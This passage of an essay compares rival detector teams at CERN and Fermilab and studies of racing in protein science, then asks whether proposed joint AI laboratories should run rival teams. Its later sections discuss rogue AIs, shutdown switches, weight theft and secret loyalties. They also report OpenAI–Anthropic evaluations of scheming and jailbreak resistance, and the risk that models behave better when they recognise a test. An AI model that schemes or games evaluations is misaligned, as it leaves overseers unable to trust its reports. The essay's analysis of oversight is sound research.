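DØ could therefore have hurried CDF's final checks and announcement, but not the four years of work behind them. Whether it did depends on when CDF had planned to report, which only CDF's internal timetable could show. Grannis and Montgomery's interpretation also gives their own team some credit for CDF's measurement.

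Neither team waited for strong evidence. A probability of 0.5 per cent corresponds to about 2.6 sigma, short of the three sigma usually required to claim evidence. DØ's evidence was even weaker. To test a possible frequency, the teams multiplied the cosine in the formula by an adjustable amplitude, which should be near 1 at the true frequency and near 0 far from it. At 19 trillion per second, DØ's amplitude was 2.5 standard errors above 0 and 1.6 above 1, according to Lucchesi's slides. These figures imply an amplitude of about 2.8 with a standard error of about 1.1, so the signal was nearly three times as large as a real oscillation should produce. DØ had been lucky, since a signal of the expected size would have been less than one standard error above 0.

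Both results turned out to be right. In September 2006 Fermilab announced that CDF had reached the standard for a discovery, using what Grannis and Montgomery say was essentially the same data. If CDF had waited those five months, it could have made a single, far more convincing announcement. In the meantime, theorists had an early figure that ruled out some versions of supersymmetry. Rivalry may have produced that figure some weeks sooner, after a 20-year search.

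### Rivals outside the laboratory

Competition from another laboratory has had larger effects at CERN. In 1976 its managers wanted to build LEP and, by Darriulat's account, quickly dismissed proposals for new proton colliders because they might delay it. Rubbia's plan survived partly because it reused an existing accelerator and partly because he might otherwise take it to Fermilab. Fermilab's machine was not yet good enough, but Darriulat says the threat strongly influenced CERN's decision and "very effectively accelerated" what followed. CERN began studying the antiproton source and the detector in 1977, tested the method of concentrating antiprotons, and approved UA1 as soon as the test succeeded in June 1978.

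Darriulat believes that without Rubbia the W and Z would have taken at least another six years to find. Much of the time saved was due to Rubbia's persistence and understanding of accelerators, so the threat can't account for all six years. But even a small part of six years is more time than DØ could have saved CDF.

By contrast, Darriulat calls the competition between UA1 and UA2 "relatively unimportant" and compares it to the spices in a dish. Both detectors saw the W and the Z as soon as the collider produced enough collisions, so the timing of the discoveries depended largely on the accelerator, although competition could speed up the analysis.

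The ATLAS veteran whose essay CERN published in 2022 makes a similar distinction. Many LHC physicists saw other colliders as their "most dangerous competitors", while the rivalry between detectors was local and part of the project. The main competitor was the American Superconducting Super Collider. In 1987 a European study concluded that the LHC, with its lower energy, could compete only if it produced collisions at a much higher rate. A second study in 1988 examined what that rate would do to the detectors. The two studies led to a fund for research on instruments that could survive it. The veteran also sat on the American project's scientific advisory committee, where for four years nobody was allowed to discuss raising its collider's collision rate.

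Rivalry between laboratories thus affected what CERN built and when. It later changed how the LHC teams judged their chances of finding the Higgs boson. Until the late 1990s, their test was whether any single kind of decay could reach five sigma. They relaxed that test only when the upgraded Tevatron became a competitor and its physicists proposed combining many weaker signals.

This kind of competition could also have wasted a great deal of money. The essay's author thinks the world could not have supported both giant colliders at once. Building two detectors at one collider is a much cheaper way to create competition, but it leaves the teams less to compete over.

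After 2012, ATLAS and CMS had no serious outside competitor in studying the Higgs boson, because the Tevatron had closed and no other machine could produce enough Higgs bosons. Yet the essay's author found the pressure from conferences and the race with CMS too high in those years. An internal rival can evidently keep people working hard when nobody outside threatens to beat them. But the author gives no example of a result that came sooner because of the rivalry, and a single team would also have had conference deadlines.

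Belle and Belle II, the B-physics experiments in Japan, could provide a rough test of whether rivalry brings results sooner, because only Belle had a direct rival. One could compare how long each took to publish after recording its data, but the comparison would have to allow for differences in the accelerators, team size and the difficulty of the measurements.

### The strain on staff

The essay describes 2009 to 2012 as the most exciting years of the author's life as a physicist, but also mentions "sometimes an almost unbearable stress". Any day could bring a promising plot, a mishap or a false alarm, while the rival team worked in secret. After the discovery, many physicists could not keep up with the important Higgs analyses. This may have weakened internal criticism as well as morale.

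Rob Roser, co-spokesperson of Fermilab's CDF experiment, said that colleagues had worked through many sleepless nights on the Bs result, "especially our graduate students and postdocs". He was praising their care in making sure nobody had overlooked anything. But graduate students and postdocs are also the people who most need results to get their next job, so they may find it hard to refuse such hours.

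Some of the strain had causes other than rivalry. The ATLAS essay also describes the construction years as stressful and jokes about nervous breakdowns, but the causes then were technical problems, money, and the worry that parts built all over the world would not fit together. These are individual memories, and they cannot show whether people under pressure produced worse physics. The best measurements of how pressure affects the quality of research come from biology.

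### Ten weeks sooner and less accurate

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein study structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A researcher grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it, and adjusts a model of the molecule until it matches the pattern the X-rays make. Spending longer on the crystal or the model usually gives a more accurate structure.

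This field is unusually easy to study because researchers deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive calculates or checks several measures of accuracy itself, so researchers cannot overstate the accuracy of their own work. Hill and Stein used 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind, and combined three of these measures into an index of quality. They also knew when each team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the finished structure. The interval between the two covers most of the time spent on the analysis, but not the time spent growing the crystal.

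Hill and Stein counted two teams as racing if the second had already deposited the same or a nearly identical protein when the archive released the first team's structure. But scientists hurry because they fear a rival, whether or not one exists. Important proteins should attract more competitors, so Hill and Stein also estimated how important each protein would have looked beforehand. They used features such as its type, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how often other papers would cite the structure.

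They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this scale with proteins at the 10th. The more important proteins were about 60 per cent more likely to be in a race. Teams finished work on them about two and a half months (11 per cent) sooner, and the quality of that work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins may be harder to solve, but difficulty appears to explain only a small part of the gap in quality. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, which predicts difficulty fairly well, the gap shrank by only a tenth. It also remained when they compared different projects by the same senior scientist, so careless people choosing fashionable proteins cannot explain most of it.

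Their most useful comparison is with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to solve a wide range of proteins. These groups published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they had less reason to race to be first. Their work was also worse on more important proteins, but the drop in quality was smaller. This difference suggests that competition accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.7-standard-deviation drop among other groups. The rest could be because important proteins are harder to solve in ways that weren't measured, or because the structural-genomics groups also competed to some extent.

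These groups also took only about seven months on average from collecting X-ray data to depositing a structure, compared with about 20 for ordinary laboratories. They worked on somewhat simpler proteins and often deposited a structure without writing a paper. Even so, a group that does not race for credit can be quick if its funder wants the data released.

Hill and Stein also compared structures that had been in races with those that had not, and this result fits less well. The racing teams finished about five months sooner, but their work was hardly any worse. Hill and Stein attribute this to their measure of races, which misses rivals who were feared but never appeared. The explanation is reasonable, but it means the evidence for lower quality depends mainly on the importance of the protein, not on observed races.

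They also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and randomly told each one that a rival was either very likely or very unlikely. Those expecting a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and scored 3.4 per cent lower on an index of the checks they would do before submitting. The researchers then put similar questions to 8,237 scientists across ten fields, including condensed-matter physics but not particle physics. In every field, people said they would finish sooner if they expected a rival, and in most they said they would do fewer checks. The answers concern imaginary projects and come from the small minority who replied, but they support the idea that competition itself causes the hurry.

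Hurrying slowed the field in the end. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but the first improved version of a structure took 3.1 years on average to appear. Improving a structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. They do not conclude that science needs less competition, because competition may also make people work harder, a benefit they did not measure.

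### What being first is worth

How much people hurry should depend on what they lose by coming second. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein compared the winning and losing papers in 1,611 races from the same archive. The losing paper received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winning one, or 44 per cent of the pair's total. It was also nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals. Hill and Stein then asked 822 structural biologists what they expected.

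| | What scientists expected | What the archive shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first after you submit | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing if that happens | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

A made-up example shows why the mistake matters. Suppose a team can finish early with 80 per cent of the possible quality, or later with 95 per cent. It has a 65 per cent chance of beating its rival if it finishes early, and a 35 per cent chance if it finishes late. A perfect result is worth 100 points of credit, which the two teams divide. With the actual split of 56 to 44, finishing early earns the team 0.80 × (0.65 × 56 + 0.35 × 44), or 41 points on average, while finishing late earns it 46. But if the team believes that the loser gets 59 per cent less than the winner, a split of about 71 to 29, it will expect 45 points for finishing early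 and 42 for finishing late. It will then rush, even though it would earn more on average by finishing late.

Reputation also affected how citations were split. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65 per cent of the pair's citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46 per cent. ATLAS and CMS are about equally well known, so neither has this particular reason to fear coming second.

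### Why a shared laboratory is different

Structural biologists usually work in secret, in separate laboratories with no common manager, and often learn of a rival only when its paper appears. The ATLAS and CMS teams always know they have a rival, which should make them hurry more, based on Hill and Stein's evidence.

Other features of CERN reduce the harm that rivalry can do. Both teams receive their collisions at the same time, so neither can get ahead by collecting data carelessly. They can save time mainly on analysis and checking, where hasty mistakes are easier to fix. CDF strengthened its Bs result within months by reanalysing data it already had, whereas a biologist with a poor crystal has to start again. Credit is also less personal in a paper with nearly 3,000 authors, though a student whose thesis depends on the result may not feel that way.

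The biggest difference is that CERN's managers can decide when the teams report and how the laboratory presents their results. No one had that authority over the protein laboratories, although in the early days of the field a custom had a similar effect. Once a team announced that it had grown a crystal of a protein, others usually left the structure for that team to solve. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

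Hill and Stein suggest ending races early. Several teams would compete during the uncertain stage, and the first to succeed would finish the work undisturbed. This resembles Nelson's advice to try several designs and drop all but the best. But in Hill and Stein's model, a second team adds nothing once the first has succeeded, because the quality of a result depends only on how long the team spends on it. The model leaves out mistakes that only another team would notice. At a collider, ending the race early would remove most of the second detector's value as a check.

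### Rules that might reduce the haste

A laboratory that wants to keep both teams to the end could remove the reward for finishing first. If both teams report on the same day and split the credit equally, the team in the made-up example earns 40 points by finishing early and 47.5 by finishing late, so it has no reason to shorten its checks. CERN did this for the Higgs boson in 2012, and the results held up. But that is only one case, and the teams also used blind analysis and heavy internal review, so nobody can tell how much the common date contributed.

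The rule also has drawbacks. At Fermilab in 2006, it would have meant either delaying DØ's limits until CDF was ready or pressing CDF to report in March. A common date works best when the laboratory sets it late enough for the slower team to finish its checks and lets either team ask for more time.

Sharing credit more evenly would help even when the teams report at different times. Some journals, including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, have promised not to penalize a paper because a rival published a similar result shortly before. Hill and Stein discuss these promises but do not measure whether they made anyone slow down. Based on their figures, telling scientists how much credit second place really gets may be an even easier step. UA2 was willing to delay its Z paper when no prize seemed to be at stake, which fits the argument, but UA2 is a single team with an unusually patient leader.

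A shared review committee could hold both teams to the same standard before either announced anything. But it would have to see both results, which would make leaks more likely, and its members might pass the same mistaken idea to both teams. ATLAS and CMS have avoided even a joint committee of statisticians. Their success in containing hasty analyses in 2011 supports careful review within each team rather than a shared committee.

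A safer job for a common committee would be to check that each team chose its method and standard of evidence before looking at the data, and then kept to them. CDF set such a standard for itself in 2006. The committee could register these plans without telling either team what the other had found, and a team tempted to publish early would have to explain why it was changing its own rule.

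## What proposals for a joint AI laboratory say about one team or several

Few of the proposed joint AI laboratories would have rival teams, so a committee to register such teams' plans would have little to do in most of them. The people proposing these laboratories often cite CERN, but they mostly discuss how many AI projects the world should have. They only occasionally address the separate question of whether one laboratory should give two teams the same task.

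### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The phrase "CERN for AI" has no fixed meaning. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has used it for an institution that would pool Europe's resources. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) work out what that might look like in *Building CERN for AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They propose a European laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI, costing €30–35 billion over its first three years. They admire CERN's sense of mission but take their research structure mainly from ARPA, the American defence research agency.

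*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single facility with the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. It cites CERN as a laboratory that controls a technology by concentrating it in one place. That description fits the accelerator but leaves out the separate collaborations that study its collisions.

*The International AGI Project Series* (2026), by the research group Forethought, suggests that a better precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, because people would use artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly for commerce. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

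Seven European countries have already begun to set up a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which they launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion, about a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues asked for, and the starting date in the second quarter of 2027.

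Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a news summary written by AI, puts EFAI's computing time at 100 million GPU hours a year (a GPU is the type of chip used to train most AI models). If that is right, EFAI will have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running day and night. The Centre for Future Generations reported in 2025 that private companies were building clusters of more than 100,000 chips. Two EFAI teams could hardly both train models on that scale. But the laboratory is meant to study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, and early experiments of that kind may need less computing power.

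### How many teams each plan provides for

The Centre for Future Generations proposes a laboratory with many teams working on different problems. In some programmes, a director would coordinate universities and companies across Europe. In others, an in-house team would do sensitive research or large jobs such as scaling up a model, often at a secure site. The in-house teams would not compete with the outside ones. Managers would choose the arrangement based on how sensitive the problem was and what kind of work it needed.

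The plan calls this placing "multiple bold bets" and says the laboratory would be worthwhile even if only a tenth of its programmes met their goals. There is good reason to fund many teams, since 20 programmes that each had an independent 10 per cent chance of success would have an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of producing at least one success.

It does not protect the laboratory from a team that wrongly believes it has succeeded. On average, two of the 20 programmes would succeed and 18 would fail. If one failed programme in ten mistakenly reported success, the laboratory would hear of 3.8 successes on average, nearly half of them false. A laboratory therefore has more need of someone to repeat its results when its programmes are less likely to succeed.

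The plan would also make it awkward to add rival teams later, because teams would normally share information and staff called systems engineers would carry ideas between programmes. A team that withheld information without a clear security reason could lose its programme. Under this rule, ATLAS and CMS would have needed an exception to hide their Higgs results from each other in 2012.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, comes closer to proposing rivals. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) calls for a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies, but does not say how many. Governments would supply most of the money but would not run the laboratories. All would share the mission of building AI systems that could defend humanity against "rogue" AIs pursuing harmful goals. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards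 and might pool compute and some of the funding. Bengio wants the laboratories to try different approaches and share their progress, with slight competitive pressure between them, but he does not ask any of them to repeat another's work.

MAGIC would have one facility. Its member countries would require cloud-computing companies to block any training run elsewhere that used more than a set amount of compute. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. *Taking control* (2023) recommends the same consortium as an alternative to a race between corporations. Hausenloy and colleagues allow that MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although this would be harder to secure and control.

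In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that a group of democracies led by the United States ban the most advanced training outside their joint project and hire "a company or companies" to build AGI. The project could therefore pay two companies to compete, but would not have to. MacAskill would put half of the compute in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and give the leaders of every founding member access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

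MacAskill's draft treaty, which appears in full in the newsletter version of his Forethought note *An international project to develop AGI*, requires two-thirds of the votes to choose the developer. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. If every share carried a vote, all the founders together would have 67 per cent, just over two-thirds. The United States could not choose the developer alone, and presumably could not add a second one alone either.

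In February 2026, the physicist Andreas Hoecker presented CERN's experience at a meeting in Switzerland for people who build open-source language models. In his slides, *The ATLAS Experiment at CERN* (Hoecker, 2026), he advises them to join forces when a project is too large for any one group, and to choose openly between competing designs. He says such choices are hard in a collaboration that works by consensus, because people have already spent years on each option. He gives no argument in the slides for keeping a rival team. But ATLAS has always had a rival, so its history cannot show how well his advice would work for a collaboration without one.

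| Proposal | Teams | Who controls compute | Who checks the work | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Many, on different problems | The laboratory's managers, with at least a quarter reserved for basic research | Expert panels and two independent boards | A few large successes can pay for many failures |
| Bengio | Several independent laboratories | The laboratories, perhaps through a shared pool | Multilateral governance, with common safety standards | No single point of failure, and less concentrated power |
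| Hausenloy and colleagues | One facility, or possibly a network of fewer than ten | MAGIC, with a ban on large training runs elsewhere | Constant oversight that can halt training | Control over dangerous AI before anyone builds it |
| MacAskill | One project, using one or more companies | Founding members, each with access to shutdown switches | Member countries vote on deployment; tester not named | Time to slow down, without giving one country control |
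| Hoecker, on ATLAS | One collaboration | A computing grid of 170 centres that serves all the LHC experiments | Independent expert reviewers | The work is too large for one group |

### Who would check the results

Petropoulos and colleagues describe checks in the most detail. A panel of outside experts would follow each programme. A Mission Alignment Board would audit the laboratory's strategy, and a Scaling and Deployment Board would audit how well it followed its safety and security rules. Both boards would report to the member countries.

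The panels would be closest to the research but not very independent of it. The director of research would appoint each panel, and its members would spend three months helping to refine a programme, recommend whether to approve it, and later evaluate it. This is closer to a collaboration's internal review than to a second detector. Drawing on particle physics, Hoecker warns that expert reviewers should be able to recommend stopping a weak project but that this happens too rarely.

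*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends internal audits and a team that would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. This team would be separate from the people managing the risks, so that nobody would assess their own work. But if it relied on the developers' data and tests, it could repeat their errors.

MAGIC's secrecy would make outside checks difficult. Hausenloy and colleagues want scientists to work in separate compartments and research to be carefully vetted before anyone shares it, even with researchers from member countries. The compartments would limit what a spy could learn, but the groups inside them could check each other only if two worked on the same problem and someone compared their answers.

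MacAskill's draft treaty requires extensive testing to reduce the risk that people lose control of AGI, but it does not specify who would do it. Member countries would decide when to deploy a model by a two-thirds vote, and their evidence might come entirely from the company that built the model.

An outside examiner could supply other evidence without building AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. An outside examiner would cost far less than a second team of developers, but examiners who have never built such a model may not know where its developers are likely to have made mistakes.

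### The arguments for several teams

In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio is mainly concerned with what happens after a laboratory fails. He argues that if one laboratory creates a rogue AI and the network has been sharing its progress, the rogue AI will face several well-behaved AIs that are at least as capable. He summarizes the plan as depending on strong democratic governance and on avoiding a single point of failure and excessive concentration of power.

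A second detector at CERN helps to expose mistakes before people rely on them, but this depends on the two teams working independently. Bengio's laboratories would lose some of their independence because they would have to share their methods so that none fell behind.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of five laboratories has a 2 per cent chance of creating a rogue AI. If the risks are unrelated, the chance that at least one laboratory creates one is 9.6 per cent, almost five times the risk from a single laboratory, but all five will almost never fail together. If half of each laboratory's risk instead comes from a flaw in a method they all use, the chance of at least one rogue AI falls to 5.9 per cent, but the chance that all five fail at once, leaving no sound AI for defence, rises to 1 per cent. In either case, the network is safer than one laboratory only if sound AIs can usually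 defeat a rogue one. Bengio assumes that they can, which is probably the weakest step in his argument.

Another argument for several teams is that a single one would have too much power. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson judge that one Western project is probably worse than several because it would make a coup or a permanent dictatorship easier, though they stress how uncertain they are. A government could write checks and balances into the project's rules, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that rules would restrain a project that had become powerful enough to ignore them, and competitors would be harder to remove.

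This argument supports separate institutions much more than two teams in one laboratory. If the same board funds both teams and can order either to hand over its models, a second team hardly reduces the board's power. Bengio wants his laboratories to be independent so that no single authority can control them all.

A second team inside the laboratory could still make abuses harder to hide. Hadshar and Davidson worry about secret loyalties, where someone trains an AI to serve one person or group without others knowing. With several projects, more people have the expertise to discover this and a reason to expose it. Members of a rival team in the same laboratory would have the expertise, but they would have less reason to speak up if the person they had to accuse also controlled their budget.

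The argument for varied approaches has the widest support. Bengio says research does best when groups pursue different ideas independently and then share what they learn. He notes that only a few laboratories made most of the early advances behind deep learning. Even Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a greater variety of research groups would probably speed up AI safety research. Petropoulos and colleagues would get variety by giving teams different problems. That may produce more inventions, but teams can compare their methods directly only if they work on the same problem.

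### The arguments for one

People who favour a single project mainly want to prevent a race. Companies that fear being overtaken have reason to neglect safety, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect unsafe systems to win in a competitive market. MacAskill wants a monopoly, at least briefly, so that its managers can slow down when AI begins to improve very quickly. He thinks even being able to pause for a few months could be hugely valuable.

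Hadshar and Davidson reply that regulation could restrain a race, and that competitors may also try to outdo each other on safety. Competitors might look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, or build safer products because customers want them. Customer demand encourages safety only if customers can tell which product is safer. It would also be a weak motive in a publicly funded laboratory that sold little, although the laboratory's teams could still gain by finding each other's faults.

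Hadshar and Davidson also point out that teams within a single project might race each other, a problem that would remain after a merger. A laboratory that set up two teams would bring back some of the pressure the merger was supposed to remove. But the same managers could order both teams to stop, which is an advantage over competing companies. MacAskill's argument for a monopoly therefore does not rule out two teams inside it.

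Security is another reason to have fewer projects. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has in effect stolen the model. If each of five projects had a 4 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a year, and the risks were unrelated, the chance of at least one theft would be 18 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for a single project with the same defences. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to have more money for security and better access to government protection.

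They also give reasons why the gap might be smaller. One large project would be a more attractive target, so attackers would try harder and perhaps earlier, and it would have many staff and buildings to protect. Governments could also make several projects meet high security standards. In the example, merging five projects would still reduce the risk unless it made theft from the single project more than four times as likely. Two teams in one laboratory could share guards and networks, so a second team should add less risk than a second company. But if the teams shared everything, one intruder could steal both models.

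The last argument for a single project is that it can do more with the same people and chips. Hausenloy and colleagues think exclusive access to the best resources would attract leading researchers, and MacAskill wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Dividing the compute between two teams would undo part of that gain. Hadshar and Davidson answer that the market can support a second project if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, and that competition may produce enough innovation to make up for the duplication. Only the second answer would apply to a joint laboratory without large revenues, and the laboratory would have to persuade its member countries to pay in advance.

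How people weigh these arguments depends partly on which danger they fear most. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of disaster from AI with unintended goals below 10 per cent, and concede that a higher risk might justify a single project. MacAskill tentatively favours an international monopoly, but says in a footnote that he has become more hesitant since he first wrote his note. This is partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to lead companies to make AI do what people intend.

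Some of Forethought's ideas combine one project with many. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project that would do only the initial training and safety testing, while private companies adapted its models and sold access to them. Another note in Forethought's series suggests reserving only the most dangerous abilities, particularly AI research, for the joint project and letting others develop useful ones such as forecasting. Both arrangements would spread power and keep some competition, but a single project would still do the most dangerous work, and no second team would repeat it.

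## Which parts of the CERN arrangement would carry over to AI

No joint AI laboratory has yet given two teams the same task, so any conclusion about one has to be inferred from AI companies, physics and the American weapons laboratories. One way to do this is to ask which of the conditions that made a second detector worthwhile at CERN would also hold at a joint AI laboratory.

### What it costs to divide compute

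Running CMS reduces the number of collisions in ATLAS by only about 9 per cent. Two equal AI teams would each get only half of a fixed supply of compute, because a chip that is training one team's model cannot train the other's at the same time.

A team with half the compute does not end up with a model half as good. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests to place the models on a single scale of capability, C. They related it to training compute by

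C = k ln F + b

where F is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. As algorithms improve, b rises and a team needs less compute to reach the same capability. The central estimate is that the amount needed falls sixfold each year. A team with half the compute therefore has to wait until algorithms are twice as efficient, which takes ln 2/ln 6 years, or about 4.6 months.

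The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 to 50. At 50 the delay is about two months, and at 1 the algorithms do not improve, so the smaller team never catches up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used a threefold estimate, which gives 7.6 months. The delay shrinks if the laboratory also buys more chips every year. With k at 0.168, halving the compute lowers capability by 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 units. The leading models were gaining 0.55 units a year from better algorithms and more compute together, and at that pace a team makes up 0.12 units in two and a half months.

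These figures hold only if a team with half the compute improves its algorithms as fast as before. It probably would not, because researchers need compute to try out their ideas. Suppose its algorithms improve at four-fifths of the normal pace. To match what an undivided team achieves in a year, it needs that year's algorithmic progress plus another 0.39 years' worth to make up for the missing chips. At the slower pace, that takes 1.39/0.8, or about 1.7 years, so the team is nearly nine months late and falls further behind each year. The two teams could recover some of the lost pace by sharing what works, but this would make them less independent.

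Even a few months' delay could matter. Ho and colleagues judged in 2025 that several leading companies were probably only months apart, and MacAskill wants a joint project partly so that it has enough of a lead to pause for a few months. A laboratory that split its compute equally between competing teams might use up that lead before it had any reason to pause. The delay would matter much less to a laboratory that studied safety and did not need the strongest model.

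The teams could also share the initial training on a huge body of text, which is the most expensive stage, and then adapt the resulting model separately. This is the closest thing in AI to a shared beam. Unlike the beam, the shared model would become part of each team's system, so any fault from the initial training could end up in both.

### Rival builders and rival examiners

ATLAS and CMS can check each other's measurements of the Higgs boson's mass because the particle has only one mass. If they had measured 126 GeV and 115 GeV, at least one would have been wrong. Two AI teams would build different models, so one team could correctly report that its model deceives users while the other correctly reports that its model does not. If both teams reported that their models were honest, neither report would confirm the other.

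A test of one team's model is a poor guide to how the other team's model will behave. Researchers working with Anthropic generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and so did models from the same company.

Two builders can still check each other's methods. If both use the same technique to make a model honest and it works for only one of them, they learn that the technique is less reliable than it looked. But a laboratory that wants the equivalent of two detectors should give one model to two teams of evaluators. A model is easy to copy and testing does not use it up, so both teams can examine it at once. Each team would need some compute, though usually much less than a builder.

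Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a dangerous fault and each evaluation team has a 70 per cent chance of finding it. One team misses it 30 per cent of the time. Two teams both miss it 9 per cent of the time if their errors are unrelated, or 13 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.2. If the second team instead builds and tests its own model, the chance of missing the fault in the first model stays at 30 per cent.

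OpenAI and Anthropic tried something close to this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies switched off some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI's tests covered four subjects:

| Subject | What OpenAI found |
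|---|---|
| Obeying the developer's instructions over the user's | The Claude models were about as good as OpenAI's best model, o3, or slightly better |
| Resisting "jailbreaks", prompts that try to get round a model's safety training | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Making up facts | The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less and made up more |
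| Scheming | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

Anthropic's tests produced some similar results. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic also published results in which a competitor's model did better than its own. A summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, says that o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most of the dimensions tested.

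The exercise also produced systematic errors of a kind that physicists would recognise. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models looked worse than o3, but they were about equal once OpenAI allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes. In another, OpenAI tested Claude with prompts that people had devised to attack other models. OpenAI acknowledges that a good score for Claude may only reflect how the prompts were chosen.

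A model that recognises a test might behave better in the test than in use. CERN does not have this problem, because particles decay in the same way whether or not anyone is recording them. In some of OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 identified in its written reasoning the kind of attack that OpenAI was attempting. If models do behave better when they recognise a test, two evaluation teams could agree and both be wrong. OpenAI also warns that its results come from deliberately difficult settings and do not directly represent how the models misbehave in the real world.

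It is hard to say how much the exercise achieved. OpenAI found the unfamiliar scenarios in Anthropic's tests useful, including some on whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", but wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. OpenAI tested the Claude models only through the API available to any customer, which gave it far less access than ATLAS and CMS have to their collisions. The models were also already on the market, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the two companies published on 27 August. Each company could comment on the other's announcements but, like UA2 in 1983, could not delay them.

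### Results that need no second team

In October 2026, two AI companies discovered within days of each other that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of a logic problem called 3-SAT, is false. The coincidence added almost nothing to anyone's confidence in the result.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives, such as "x or y or not z". The problem is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every condition. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ assignments to try. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that under the exponential time hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c greater than zero. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose exponent grows only as fast as n log log n/√(log n), which falls below cn for any fixed c once n is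 large enough.

OpenAI announced this on 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared the next day. An internal Claude model had found the core of the paper's algorithm on 16 October without human input, "independently and concurrently" with OpenAI's. In particle physics, agreement between two independent teams is one of the best reasons to believe a result. It mattered less here because both companies had written their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and one checked proof of a theorem leaves little need for another.

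Anthropic found the algorithm ten days before OpenAI announced anything, so OpenAI's announcement cannot have prompted the discovery, though competition may have hurried Anthropic's paper. CDF's measurement at Fermilab in 2006 followed much the same pattern. Explaining the algorithm later did not depend on rival models either. The researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali quickly posted simpler proofs. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as raw research data in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

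People still have to check that the computer has verified the right theorem. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) points out that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean confirms a different statement from the one intended. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. He also calculated that on any formula small enough to fit in a computer's memory, the algorithm simply tries every assignment. These valuable findings took one careful reader, not a second laboratory.

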